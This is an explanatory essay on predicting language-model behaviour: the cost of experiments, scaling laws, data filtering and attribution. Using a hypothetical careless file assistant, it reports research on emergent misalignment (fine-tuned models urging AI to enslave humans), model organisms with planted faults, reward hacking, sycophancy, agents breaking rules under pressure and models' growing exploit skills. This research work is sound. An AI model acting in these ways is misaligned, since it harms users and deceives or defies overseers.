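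Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this comparison used the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, to adjust each method's estimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the method that assumes independence tended to overestimate. Their own method works in stages, each time keeping the activations that come closest to producing the token and making variations of them. A probability of one in a billion could then be estimated as the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each easy to measure. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method beat the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the independence method could do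 better because it tended to overestimate.

These experiments differ greatly from the file assistant's situation. Each concerns a single token, which a developer could simply block. The researchers also defined the distribution of inputs, whereas nobody has a formula for the requests that customers will send.

### For which networks does access beat sampling?

ARC's later methods never run the network on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random, untrained weights. The paper's program starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

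In a test on rare events, this program used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. That many samples can't usefully estimate probabilities much below one in 5,695, but the program's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

The method relies on random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make some statistics the program leaves out much more important. The center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to calculate how accurately tiny trained networks find the second-largest number in a list. For the smallest network, which has 10 weights, researchers worked out an error rate of about one in 13,000 from a handful of operations.

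| Network | Trained? | Estimates from the weights compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weights | Yes | Much more efficient |
| 32 weights | Yes | About equal |
| 432 weights | Yes | Not yet as good |
| 2 hidden layers, about 200,000 weights | No | About 1,000 times better for the same computation |
| 4 hidden layers, about 330,000 weights | No | About 10–100 times better |
| 8 hidden layers, about 590,000 weights | No | Worse in the most detailed version |
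| Language models with 1–4 layers | Yes | Better for rare single tokens, but with the help of samples |

Researchers have beaten sampling alone on small language models by combining it with access to the models' internals. Calculation from the weights alone has clearly beaten sampling only for untrained networks and for a trained network with 10 weights. ARC writes that matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be "a major research breakthrough".

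Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes large models similarly in *Returning to ARC*. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of randomly generated mathematics problems and measure what share it solves, but nobody can calculate that share by analysing how the model works. He believes that explanations that would make this calculation possible exist for every network, but thinks the chance that finding them is practical is less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

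## Which experiments are cheap, and which need a new frontier training run?

Researchers who cannot calculate a model's behaviour from its weights have to learn about it by experiment. An experiment can cost from less than a cent to hundreds of millions of dollars, depending mainly on how early in the model's history the researcher wants to change something. Trying a new prompt only requires using the finished model once, but trying different pretraining data requires paying for the whole of training again.

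### From a prompt to a training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of training from the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour) × (price per chip-hour)

The chip they assume can do 989 trillion operations a second, but they expect developers to achieve only 15–35% of that in pretraining, at $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each therefore takes

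6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

or about $1.30 of computing. The table gives similar rough figures for other experiments. The first four rows assume an open-weight model of this size.

| Experiment | What the researcher changes | Causal question | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | Does this wording or fact affect the behaviour? | Under a cent per run |
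| Changed activation | Intermediate values during one run | Does this part carry the relevant information? | Under a cent per run |
| Ablation | One part, by switching it off | Does the behaviour depend on this part? | Under a cent per part |
| Small fine-tune | The weights, using a few thousand examples | What else does the model learn from these examples? | A few dollars |
| Model organism | The weights, until the model shows a chosen fault | Is this fault possible, and can our tools find it? | From a few dollars to thousands, with data and tests |
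| Small model trained from scratch | The data, their order or the learning rule | How does this choice affect the result of training? | $270 for a billion weights and 20 billion tokens |
| Frontier training run | The same, at full scale | The same, for the most capable models | $490 million for Grok 4 |

A developer could run the quickest of these experiments on the file assistant in an afternoon. Rewording the instruction about backups shows whether the wording matters. For an ablation, the developer sets the activations of one part of the model to zero, or to their average over many texts, and checks whether the assistant still follows the instruction. But Barez and colleagues point out that an ablation shows only that the finished model needs the part, not that the model acquired the ability because the part formed. To test that, researchers have to change the training.

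Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would bring a record run in late 2026 to about $2.9 billion. An older Epoch AI estimate, a factor of 2.4 a year, would give $1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the record training cost in Epoch AI's database rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, but the database has cost estimates for only some models.

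### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Cheap fine-tuning has already led to an important discovery: emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to do one narrow task badly starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the result in February 2025, and describe how they found it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

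They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The requests never mentioned security. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected.

The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

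To find out what caused this, the researchers trained three kinds of comparison model. They trained the first on secure code, to test whether any fine-tuning on code would have the same effect. They trained the second to comply with harmful requests, to test whether the original model had simply stopped refusing them. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the examples.

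They found the same effect with numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed that instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting examples, which often contained numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

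Other experiments required open weights. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, with several random seeds and tested it every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code became steadily more likely than those trained on secure code to choose misaligned answers. The two groups had begun to differ in their coding earlier, and that difference kept growing, so a developer could not easily remove the problem by stopping training early. The effect also appeared in a version of the model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

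The researchers expected the model to learn only the narrow task, and they write that the result surprised others in the field too. They see this surprise as a sign of how far the field is from a mature science. The experiments cost so little that other groups could follow up quickly. One group found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, and that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can now use activations to predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment, and to flag training examples likely to cause unwanted traits before training starts.

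This is good evidence for the optimists, since cheap experiments made a complete surprise partly predictable within about a year. But the explanations came after the effect was found, and no theory had predicted it. Betley and colleagues note that most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic, and that their eight questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Faults made on purpose

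Medical researchers give mice a disease to test treatments for it, and AI researchers use model organisms in the same way. They fine-tune a model on examples of a fault, then try to detect or remove the fault. Because they put the fault there, they know whether they have succeeded.

Small organisms are especially cheap. By the formula above, fine-tuning a model with 0.5 billion weights on three million tokens would cost about two cents. In follow-up work that Betley and colleagues summarise, researchers fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained only a very small set of added weights, which makes it easier to find what changed.

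The developer of the file assistant could fine-tune a copy on 6,000 records of careless deletions and give it to an audit team that doesn't know what is wrong with it. If the team finds the fault, its methods can find faults of this kind. But the exercise can't show how likely ordinary training is to make an assistant careless. The team might also miss a fault that developed over months of reinforcement learning, because it might look different inside the network from one a developer added in an hour.

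### Questions about the whole of training

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from its pretraining data, so it is a poor way to find out what the model would be like without some of that data. Barez and colleagues note that training a finished model to "unlearn" something may hide the knowledge without removing it.

The order of the data can matter too. In one reported experiment, a model that saw one task before another stored the two in separate circuits, and later refusal training had a more targeted effect. Nobody can reproduce this on a finished model by training it on a few thousand more examples.

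Reinforcement learning is hard to study on a small scale because it strengthens actions that score well, so a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn anything. A small model that never completes a day-long programming task can't show which shortcuts a stronger model would learn from such tasks. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task together (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and what a model learns from one kind may affect its behaviour in another. A company could repeat only the reinforcement learning stage, starting from the saved pretrained weights, but even that can be very expensive.

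Developers usually do a frontier training run only once, so they have no control group of models trained the same way except for the choice under study. OpenAI's Astra took fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which change was responsible.

Even a single matched pair would not be enough, because models trained with different seeds can behave differently. If *s* is the standard deviation between seeds and each group has *n* models, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is

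s × √(2/n)

Suppose that leaving careless deletions out of the training data lowers the average number of lost backups from 10 to 5 per 10,000 tasks, and that the standard deviation between seeds is 4. With ten models in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.8, so a difference of 5 stands out. With one model in each group, the standard error is 5.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer also couldn't calculate that standard error, because the variation between seeds can't be estimated from one model per group.

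Companies experiment before a large run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for synthetic data, unreleased models and experiments at various scales. Developers therefore know more about the effects of their choices than outsiders do, but they rarely repeat the final run.

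### One collider and one universe

Physicists also depend on expensive, one-of-a-kind machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. But the collider has produced an enormous number of collisions, so physicists can count the outcomes and calculate the uncertainty. Two teams with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, check each other's results, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012.

For anyone studying how a finished frontier model behaves, the model is like the collider, because they can run it billions of times. Studying why training produced that behaviour is more like cosmology. Cosmologists have only one universe and can't make another with less dark matter, but they can use a theory to calculate how such a universe would have developed. AI developers have no such theory, but they can train a second model if someone pays for it.

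### The price of testing one data choice

Researchers could test the effect of removing all examples of careless deletion from the pretraining data by training ten models with the examples and ten without, giving each pair its own seed. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 135 hours on one chip.

| Model | One run | Ten seeds per group (20 runs) |
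|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | $270 | $5,400 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | $46,500 | $930,000 |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $9.8 billion |
| Record run in late 2026, if costs rose 3.5 times a year | $2.9 billion | $58 billion |

Across Denain and Wu's full range of prices and chip efficiency, the smallest study could cost about $2,900 to $13,500. A university group could afford that, but a model this small could not do the file assistant's job. The group would have to measure something simpler, such as how readily the model completes a careless command, and then ask whether the result holds for larger models.

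The study with models the size of Grok 4 would cost about as much as the James Webb Space Telescope, or about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*. It could in principle finish all 20 runs in four and a half months.

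So the money and the chips exist, but a company could instead use them to train one model with 20 times as much computing. The computing used for frontier models has grown fivefold each year, so that equals almost two years of growth. Few companies would give up such a lead to learn the effect of one data choice. Doing the 20 runs one after another would need fewer chips but far more time. Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to last about nine months by around 2027, so 20 in a row would take about 15 years.

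### Filtering the data of smaller models

Researchers have already done this kind of experiment with smaller models. Barez and colleagues describe one such study, *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological weapons and other biological hazards from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the dangerous knowledge, and attackers had difficulty adding it later by fine-tuning. Researchers later removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' useful abilities. This method became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of scale. Nobody knows yet whether filtering remains effective and affordable for frontier models.

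Removing training data can also have effects that are hard to predict. In one study, deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained. Researchers therefore have to test how the new model handles the remaining data, as well as whether it has lost the targeted ability.

Moonshot has tried removing training data for a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company took out material on cyberattacks before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3. But Maier explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and differs mainly in its later training. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what would happen if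 Moonshot removed such material from the pretraining data.

### Checkpoints from open training runs

Olsson and colleagues found from checkpoints that induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a repeated sequence, formed abruptly in the models they studied, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text.

That timing across checkpoints suggested a cause but did not prove one. To establish the cause, the team had to train new models with an architecture that made the necessary circuit easier to form. Models with several layers then gained the ability earlier, and single-layer models, which otherwise never gained it, did so too.

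Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with different data. If they change only the last 5% of training, 20 branches cost as much as one full run, or $490 million for a model like Grok 4. But all the branches share the same early training, so researchers can't use them to measure the effect of early data or how much results would vary between complete runs. Outsiders can run these experiments only on much smaller open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, and the largest Pythia model trained repeatedly with different seeds has only 410 million weights.

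### Estimating the effect of removing data

Training data attribution aims to avoid retraining altogether. Researchers estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a particular example had counted for more or less in training. The classic method, influence functions, uses

influence = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L measures how the example's loss changes with each weight, and ∇M does the same for the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a deletion command. H describes how the loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. The formula includes H because a small push moves the weights further in directions that hardly affect the rest of the data. To estimate the effect of removing one of *n* examples, researchers multiply the influence by −1/*n*.

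H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true. Barez and colleagues report that the original method performs poorly for such reasons. Newer versions estimate how the finished weights would shift if one example counted slightly more while the model's other predictions stayed close to their current values. They estimate this shift well, but it is not the same as the change from retraining from scratch without the example.

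Researchers test attribution methods by retraining models on random parts of the data and comparing the results with the methods' predictions. This is only affordable for small models. *GRASP* (2026) used models with 50 million weights, because each check meant retraining a model on every chosen subset. *LoRIF* (2026) used only 1,024 training sequences and GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many. The *LoRIF* test took 2,550 training runs, because for each of 50 seeds the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 that each left out one example.

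Even these checks are difficult, because results vary with the random seed used in training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that training noise and using few subsets both distort the usual score, and that after correcting for them the check needs much less compute. *STRIDE* (2026) tries to avoid repeated retraining by modelling how subsets of the data shift a model's activations.

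Attribution works best when a few examples have a clear effect. *DATE-LM* (2025) put false facts into training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, and used attribution to find the examples responsible. After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject, the model repeated the false facts less often than it did when simpler methods chose which examples to remove.

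The file assistant's carelessness might instead come from millions of documents that each contribute a little. Adding up their separate influences could give the wrong total, because the effect of one document can depend on which others remain, as it did with the personal information. A developer could use attribution to choose which documents to remove, but would still have to train a new model without them to find out whether the assistant became safer.

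## Can regularities found in today's models predict more capable ones?

Developers could avoid many expensive training runs if they could predict how a large model will turn out from smaller or earlier ones. They can already predict the loss, sometimes to within 1%. Simon and colleagues see such successes as the start of learning mechanics, the theory of training they expect to emerge. But the developer of the file assistant wants to know whether its successor will delete backups, and can't tell that from a lower loss.

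### The evidence for learning mechanics

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence and compare each with a way physicists have made progress.

Researchers can calculate the whole course of training exactly for some simplified networks, much as physicists can calculate the motion of a simple pendulum. One example is a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. For suitable data and starting weights, the calculation shows that the network learns the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

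Other calculations become easier if researchers treat a network as infinitely large. Physicists derive the gas laws for infinitely many molecules, and the laws still work for the air in a bottle. Researchers can describe the neurons in an infinitely wide network as a population instead of tracking each one. They found that such a network can train in two ways. If its outputs start large, the weights barely move and the network keeps its initial features, but if they start small, the weights have to move further and the network learns new features.

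Some measured quantities follow simple rules, as the length of a spring does. One example is the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature *s*, and a weight is at distance *x* from the lowest point. The slope there is *sx*, so one training step of size η moves the weight to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If *s* is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and leaves the weight further from the minimum. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. With a step size of 0.01, it levels off near 200.

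Researchers have also worked out how some hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, depend on one another. If the developer doubles both the step size and the number of examples per step and halves the number of steps, plain gradient descent often takes nearly the same path.

Networks with different designs often learn similar things. In one experiment, three differently designed image generators produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If such similarity is common, one theory could cover many networks.

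### Extrapolating the loss

The best-known of these regularities are the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no amount of training can lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the other constants by training small models. If they always increase *N* and *D* in the best proportion, the formula depends only on *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

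L = E + K/C^γ

Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ operations has a loss of 2.70, and one trained with 10²⁰ has a loss of 2.50. If the loss has a floor of 1.7, the part above the floor has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8. Under a power law, that part shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing, so a model trained with 10²¹ operations should have a loss of 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.34. The probability a model typically gives the correct next token would then rise from about 8% to about 10%.

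But the same two models also fit a floor of 1.5, which leads to different forecasts:

| Operations | Loss if the floor is 1.7 | Loss if the floor is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10²¹ | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| 10²² | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.96 | 1.90 |

The forecasts barely differ one step beyond the data but diverge further out. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent also grows with distance, and that a change in the training data or method can change the curve.

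Some forecasts have been very accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions and used it to forecast the loss of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much computing as any model in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% for language models with up to seven billion weights, on new sizes and new mixtures of data.

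Such accuracy depends on careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of settings on models with 4 to 34 million weights. They could see no scaling law with four combinations per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. That law held for models about ten times as large. For still larger models, separate estimates of the law disagreed, mainly about the floor, which is the level the law approaches as models grow.

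No theory yet explains where the exponents come from, so developers still have to measure them for each family of models. Simon and colleagues list predicting them as an open problem.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Testing 256 combinations of settings on a frontier model would cost far too much, so developers tune a small model and transfer the settings to the large one. One difficulty is that the best learning rate, the step size η, normally falls as a network gets wider. A method called maximal update parameterisation, or muP, corrects for this by writing

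η = η₀ × width^c

The developer finds η₀ by experiment on a small network and takes *c* from the theory. For most weights in a network trained with Adam, a widely used learning rule, *c* is −1. This is because each neuron adds up inputs from all the neurons in the previous layer, and Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. If the changes all push the same way, the sum in a neuron with 32 times as many inputs changes 32 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by 32 cancels this. So if 0.008 works best in a network 256 neurons wide, the developer should use 0.00025 in one that is 8,192 wide.

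In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate on a small model in this way and then trained models with up to 17 billion weights. Tuning on a small model can save a lot of compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. They also found that larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings, with the share of random settings that came close to the best result rising from 7.9% for their smallest models to 28.1% for models with 134 million weights.

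This is the theory's clearest practical success so far. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, accepts muP as a notable exception to a weak practical record, but argues that engineers could have found the rule by experiment or with a much simpler model.

### How far the theory reaches

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They say that deep learning became successful only recently, and that most sciences took decades to develop. They agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but point out that theories of small parts, such as muP, are already useful. They doubt that AI will make human theorists unnecessary, and think that to oversee AI, people will need a theory they can understand.

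Another objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain what a model does. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics is "the farthest from model psychology" and mostly describes aggregate statistics such as the average loss. They hope interpretability researchers will connect the two levels. *Quick Paper Review* says more bluntly that there is no hope of learning mechanics revealing the algorithms inside any particular network or helping anyone audit it.

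Model psychology covers questions such as whether the file assistant deletes backups. To predict whether the assistant's successor will delete them, a developer who had forecast the successor's loss perfectly would still need to know how loss relates to behaviour.

### From loss to abilities

Some test scores do follow smooth curves. Krajewski and colleagues relate accuracy *Q* directly to computing:

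−ln Q = A/C^α

If each tenfold increase in computing halves the left side of the formula, accuracy rises to its square root each time. A model family would then go from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller models and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 tests, the average error was two percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. However, they fitted the curves only to models that already scored at least five points better than guessing, so the method can't be used to predict when a model will first acquire an ability.

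Many tests show no such pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

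An accurate description of one model can be a poor guide to the next, as Anthropic's experience with hacking ability shows. In the Firefox test, the number of working attacks rose from 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 181 with Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this, and attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had accurately described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

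A jump like this need not mean that anything inside the model changed abruptly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. If the model completes each step 79% of the time, about 1% of its attacks succeed. At 98% per step, about two thirds succeed. Measuring the individual steps would have shown a much more gradual improvement.

Another of Anthropic's tests fits this explanation. It grades the worst crash a model can cause in open-source programs, from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest levels, about twice as many, and it also took full control of ten programs. A developer who counted only full takeovers would have had only zeros to extrapolate from. The less severe crashes gave some warning, but nobody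 had a formula for predicting the number of takeovers from them.

### Forecasting misbehaviour

Abilities at least tend to improve as models grow, but misbehaviour has no such general direction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected earlier findings that showed trends both ways. For example, larger models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, but also better at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

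*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found similarly mixed results in agents under pressure to meet a performance target. Some large models broke rules in situations where a smaller model from the same family had behaved safely, but the largest Qwen3.6 model was much safer than the version with 27 billion weights.

Canale also measured how much extra training it took to bring a fault below a fixed level in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and fitted the formula

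effort = a × N^α

For risky answers about what the model would do, α was 0.48, so a model 144 times as large would need about 11 times as much corrective training. For false answers, α was −0.05, so the amount of corrective training needed hardly changed with model size. But it rose faster among the larger models than these averages suggest. For flattery, the results were too uncertain to show whether the corrective training needed grew faster or slower than model size.

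Canale proves that small models can give too favourable a picture when several problems grow at different rates. Suppose the total effort is 100√N + N^1.2, with *N* in billions of weights. At one billion weights, the second term is only about 1% of the total, so a researcher could easily miss it. At a trillion, it is more than half.

A remedy that works on small models can do harm on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a type of training meant to make a model's answers more consistent. In models with 7 to 20 billion weights, it reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) in 58% of runs. In models with 70 billion weights, it never reduced reward hacking, which rose by 23 percentage points on average. Yet the same training reduced emergent misalignment in all ten of the large-model runs, so tests on the smaller models would have correctly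 predicted its effect on emergent misalignment but not on reward hacking.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from the training data which faults fine-tuning would make more common. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of examples and recorded which of 16 faults became more common. They tested the forecasts on the five most capable models, using sets of examples they had held back.

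Chen and colleagues asked leading AI models for forecasts, and the results were close to chance. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. They then had an AI agent read each dataset and rate how strongly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often each fault had appeared before and how prone the model already was to it. The formula was fitted to results from the other 12 models on other datasets. This method was right 69.7% of the time, and it also did better than an AI forecaster that was given weaker models' behaviour after training on the same data.

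That is progress, but a method that is wrong three times in ten can't justify releasing a dangerous system. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions. The most capable models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, were much less capable than the best models of 2026.

OpenAI's better forecasts of misbehaviour come from running the finished model on recent conversations. Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time with this method, compared with 54% when they used deliberately difficult prompts. This method can warn a developer before release, but only once the model has been trained. It is also hardest to apply to agents like the file assistant, whose actions depend on the files and services around them.

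### What people could predict before they had a theory

Perhaps developers can manage with measurements alone. Astronomers did so for a long time. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets in the late sixteenth century, and Johannes Kepler found laws in his data without knowing what caused them. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, states that

T² = a³

where *T* is a planet's year in Earth years and *a* its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away as the Earth, so its year should last √(5.2³), or 11.9 Earth years, which is correct. In 1627 Kepler published tables that let astronomers predict when Mercury would cross the face of the Sun, and Pierre Gassendi saw it do so in 1631.

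But Kepler's law in this form holds only for bodies orbiting the Sun. Jupiter's moons follow the same pattern with a different constant, which astronomers had to measure. Isaac Newton's theory of 1687 showed that the constant depends on the mass at the centre. It also let astronomers calculate how the planets pull on each other, which Le Verrier needed to predict Neptune. Today's scaling laws resemble Kepler's in that they predict new members of a model family well once researchers have measured a few, but nobody can calculate the constants for a new family.

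Simon and colleagues mention steam engines as another technology that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712, and engineers improved the design for more than a century by measuring how much water an engine could pump for each bushel of coal. They could estimate how a slightly larger engine would perform. They could not tell how much improvement was possible until Sadi Carnot studied the question in 1824. In modern terms, the highest possible efficiency is

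1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or 21%. No amount of data on existing engines would have revealed this limit directly.

In both cases, people made good predictions without a theory as long as new situations resembled old ones. They also had time to make mistakes and correct them. Boiler explosions killed many people while engineers were learning to use high-pressure steam safely and build better boilers.

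### When a first theory fails

Even if researchers find a theory that fits today's models, it may fail on much more capable ones. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares argues that first theories rarely hold up the first time they are applied to a new kind of situation. His example is Newton's mechanics, which many experiments had confirmed but which fails at high energies. He expects the first theory of how AI systems think to fail in the same way once a system is far more intelligent than people and has a real chance to act against them. Scientists can usually learn from such a failure and try again, but Soares thinks this one would be fatal.

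Newton's theory is so accurate at ordinary speeds that measurements of slow objects, however precise they seemed, could not show how fast ones would behave. For a spacecraft travelling at 17 kilometres a second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about two parts in a billion. At half the speed of light its result is 19% too low, and at 99% of the speed of light the true energy is 12 times what the formula predicts.

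*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay sympathetic to Simon and colleagues, points out that AI researchers already know the exact rules of training, whereas physicists usually discover special cases before the general law. This gives AI researchers an advantage, because gradient descent will work the same way in large models. But Soares's objection still applies to any simpler law that researchers derive or observe, because that law may depend on conditions that hold only in the models they have studied.

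### The case for small steps

A theory doesn't have to hold for a superintelligent system straight away if developers build up to one gradually. They could use each generation of models to predict the next, compare the prediction with the result and correct the theory before continuing. Similarly, physicists who sped up particles a little at a time and could measure energy to within 1% would notice the error in Newton's mechanics at about 12% of the speed of light, while it was still small. In 1901, four years before Albert Einstein published special relativity, Walter Kaufmann did find that fast electrons were harder to deflect than they should have been under Newton's laws.

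The evidence on scaling supports this approach for the loss and for some abilities. The computing power used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so the tenfold extrapolation of loss and the 6.7-fold extrapolation of test scores each cover at least a year of growth. Forecasting three years ahead at that rate would require extrapolating about 125-fold.

But a small increase in computing power can produce a large increase in ability, as may have happened between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Developers also change the data and training methods between generations, while scaling laws assume that these stay the same. Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the pretraining data breaks the link between loss and ability that their own method relies on. The next model may therefore belong to a new family whose scaling-law constants developers have not yet measured.

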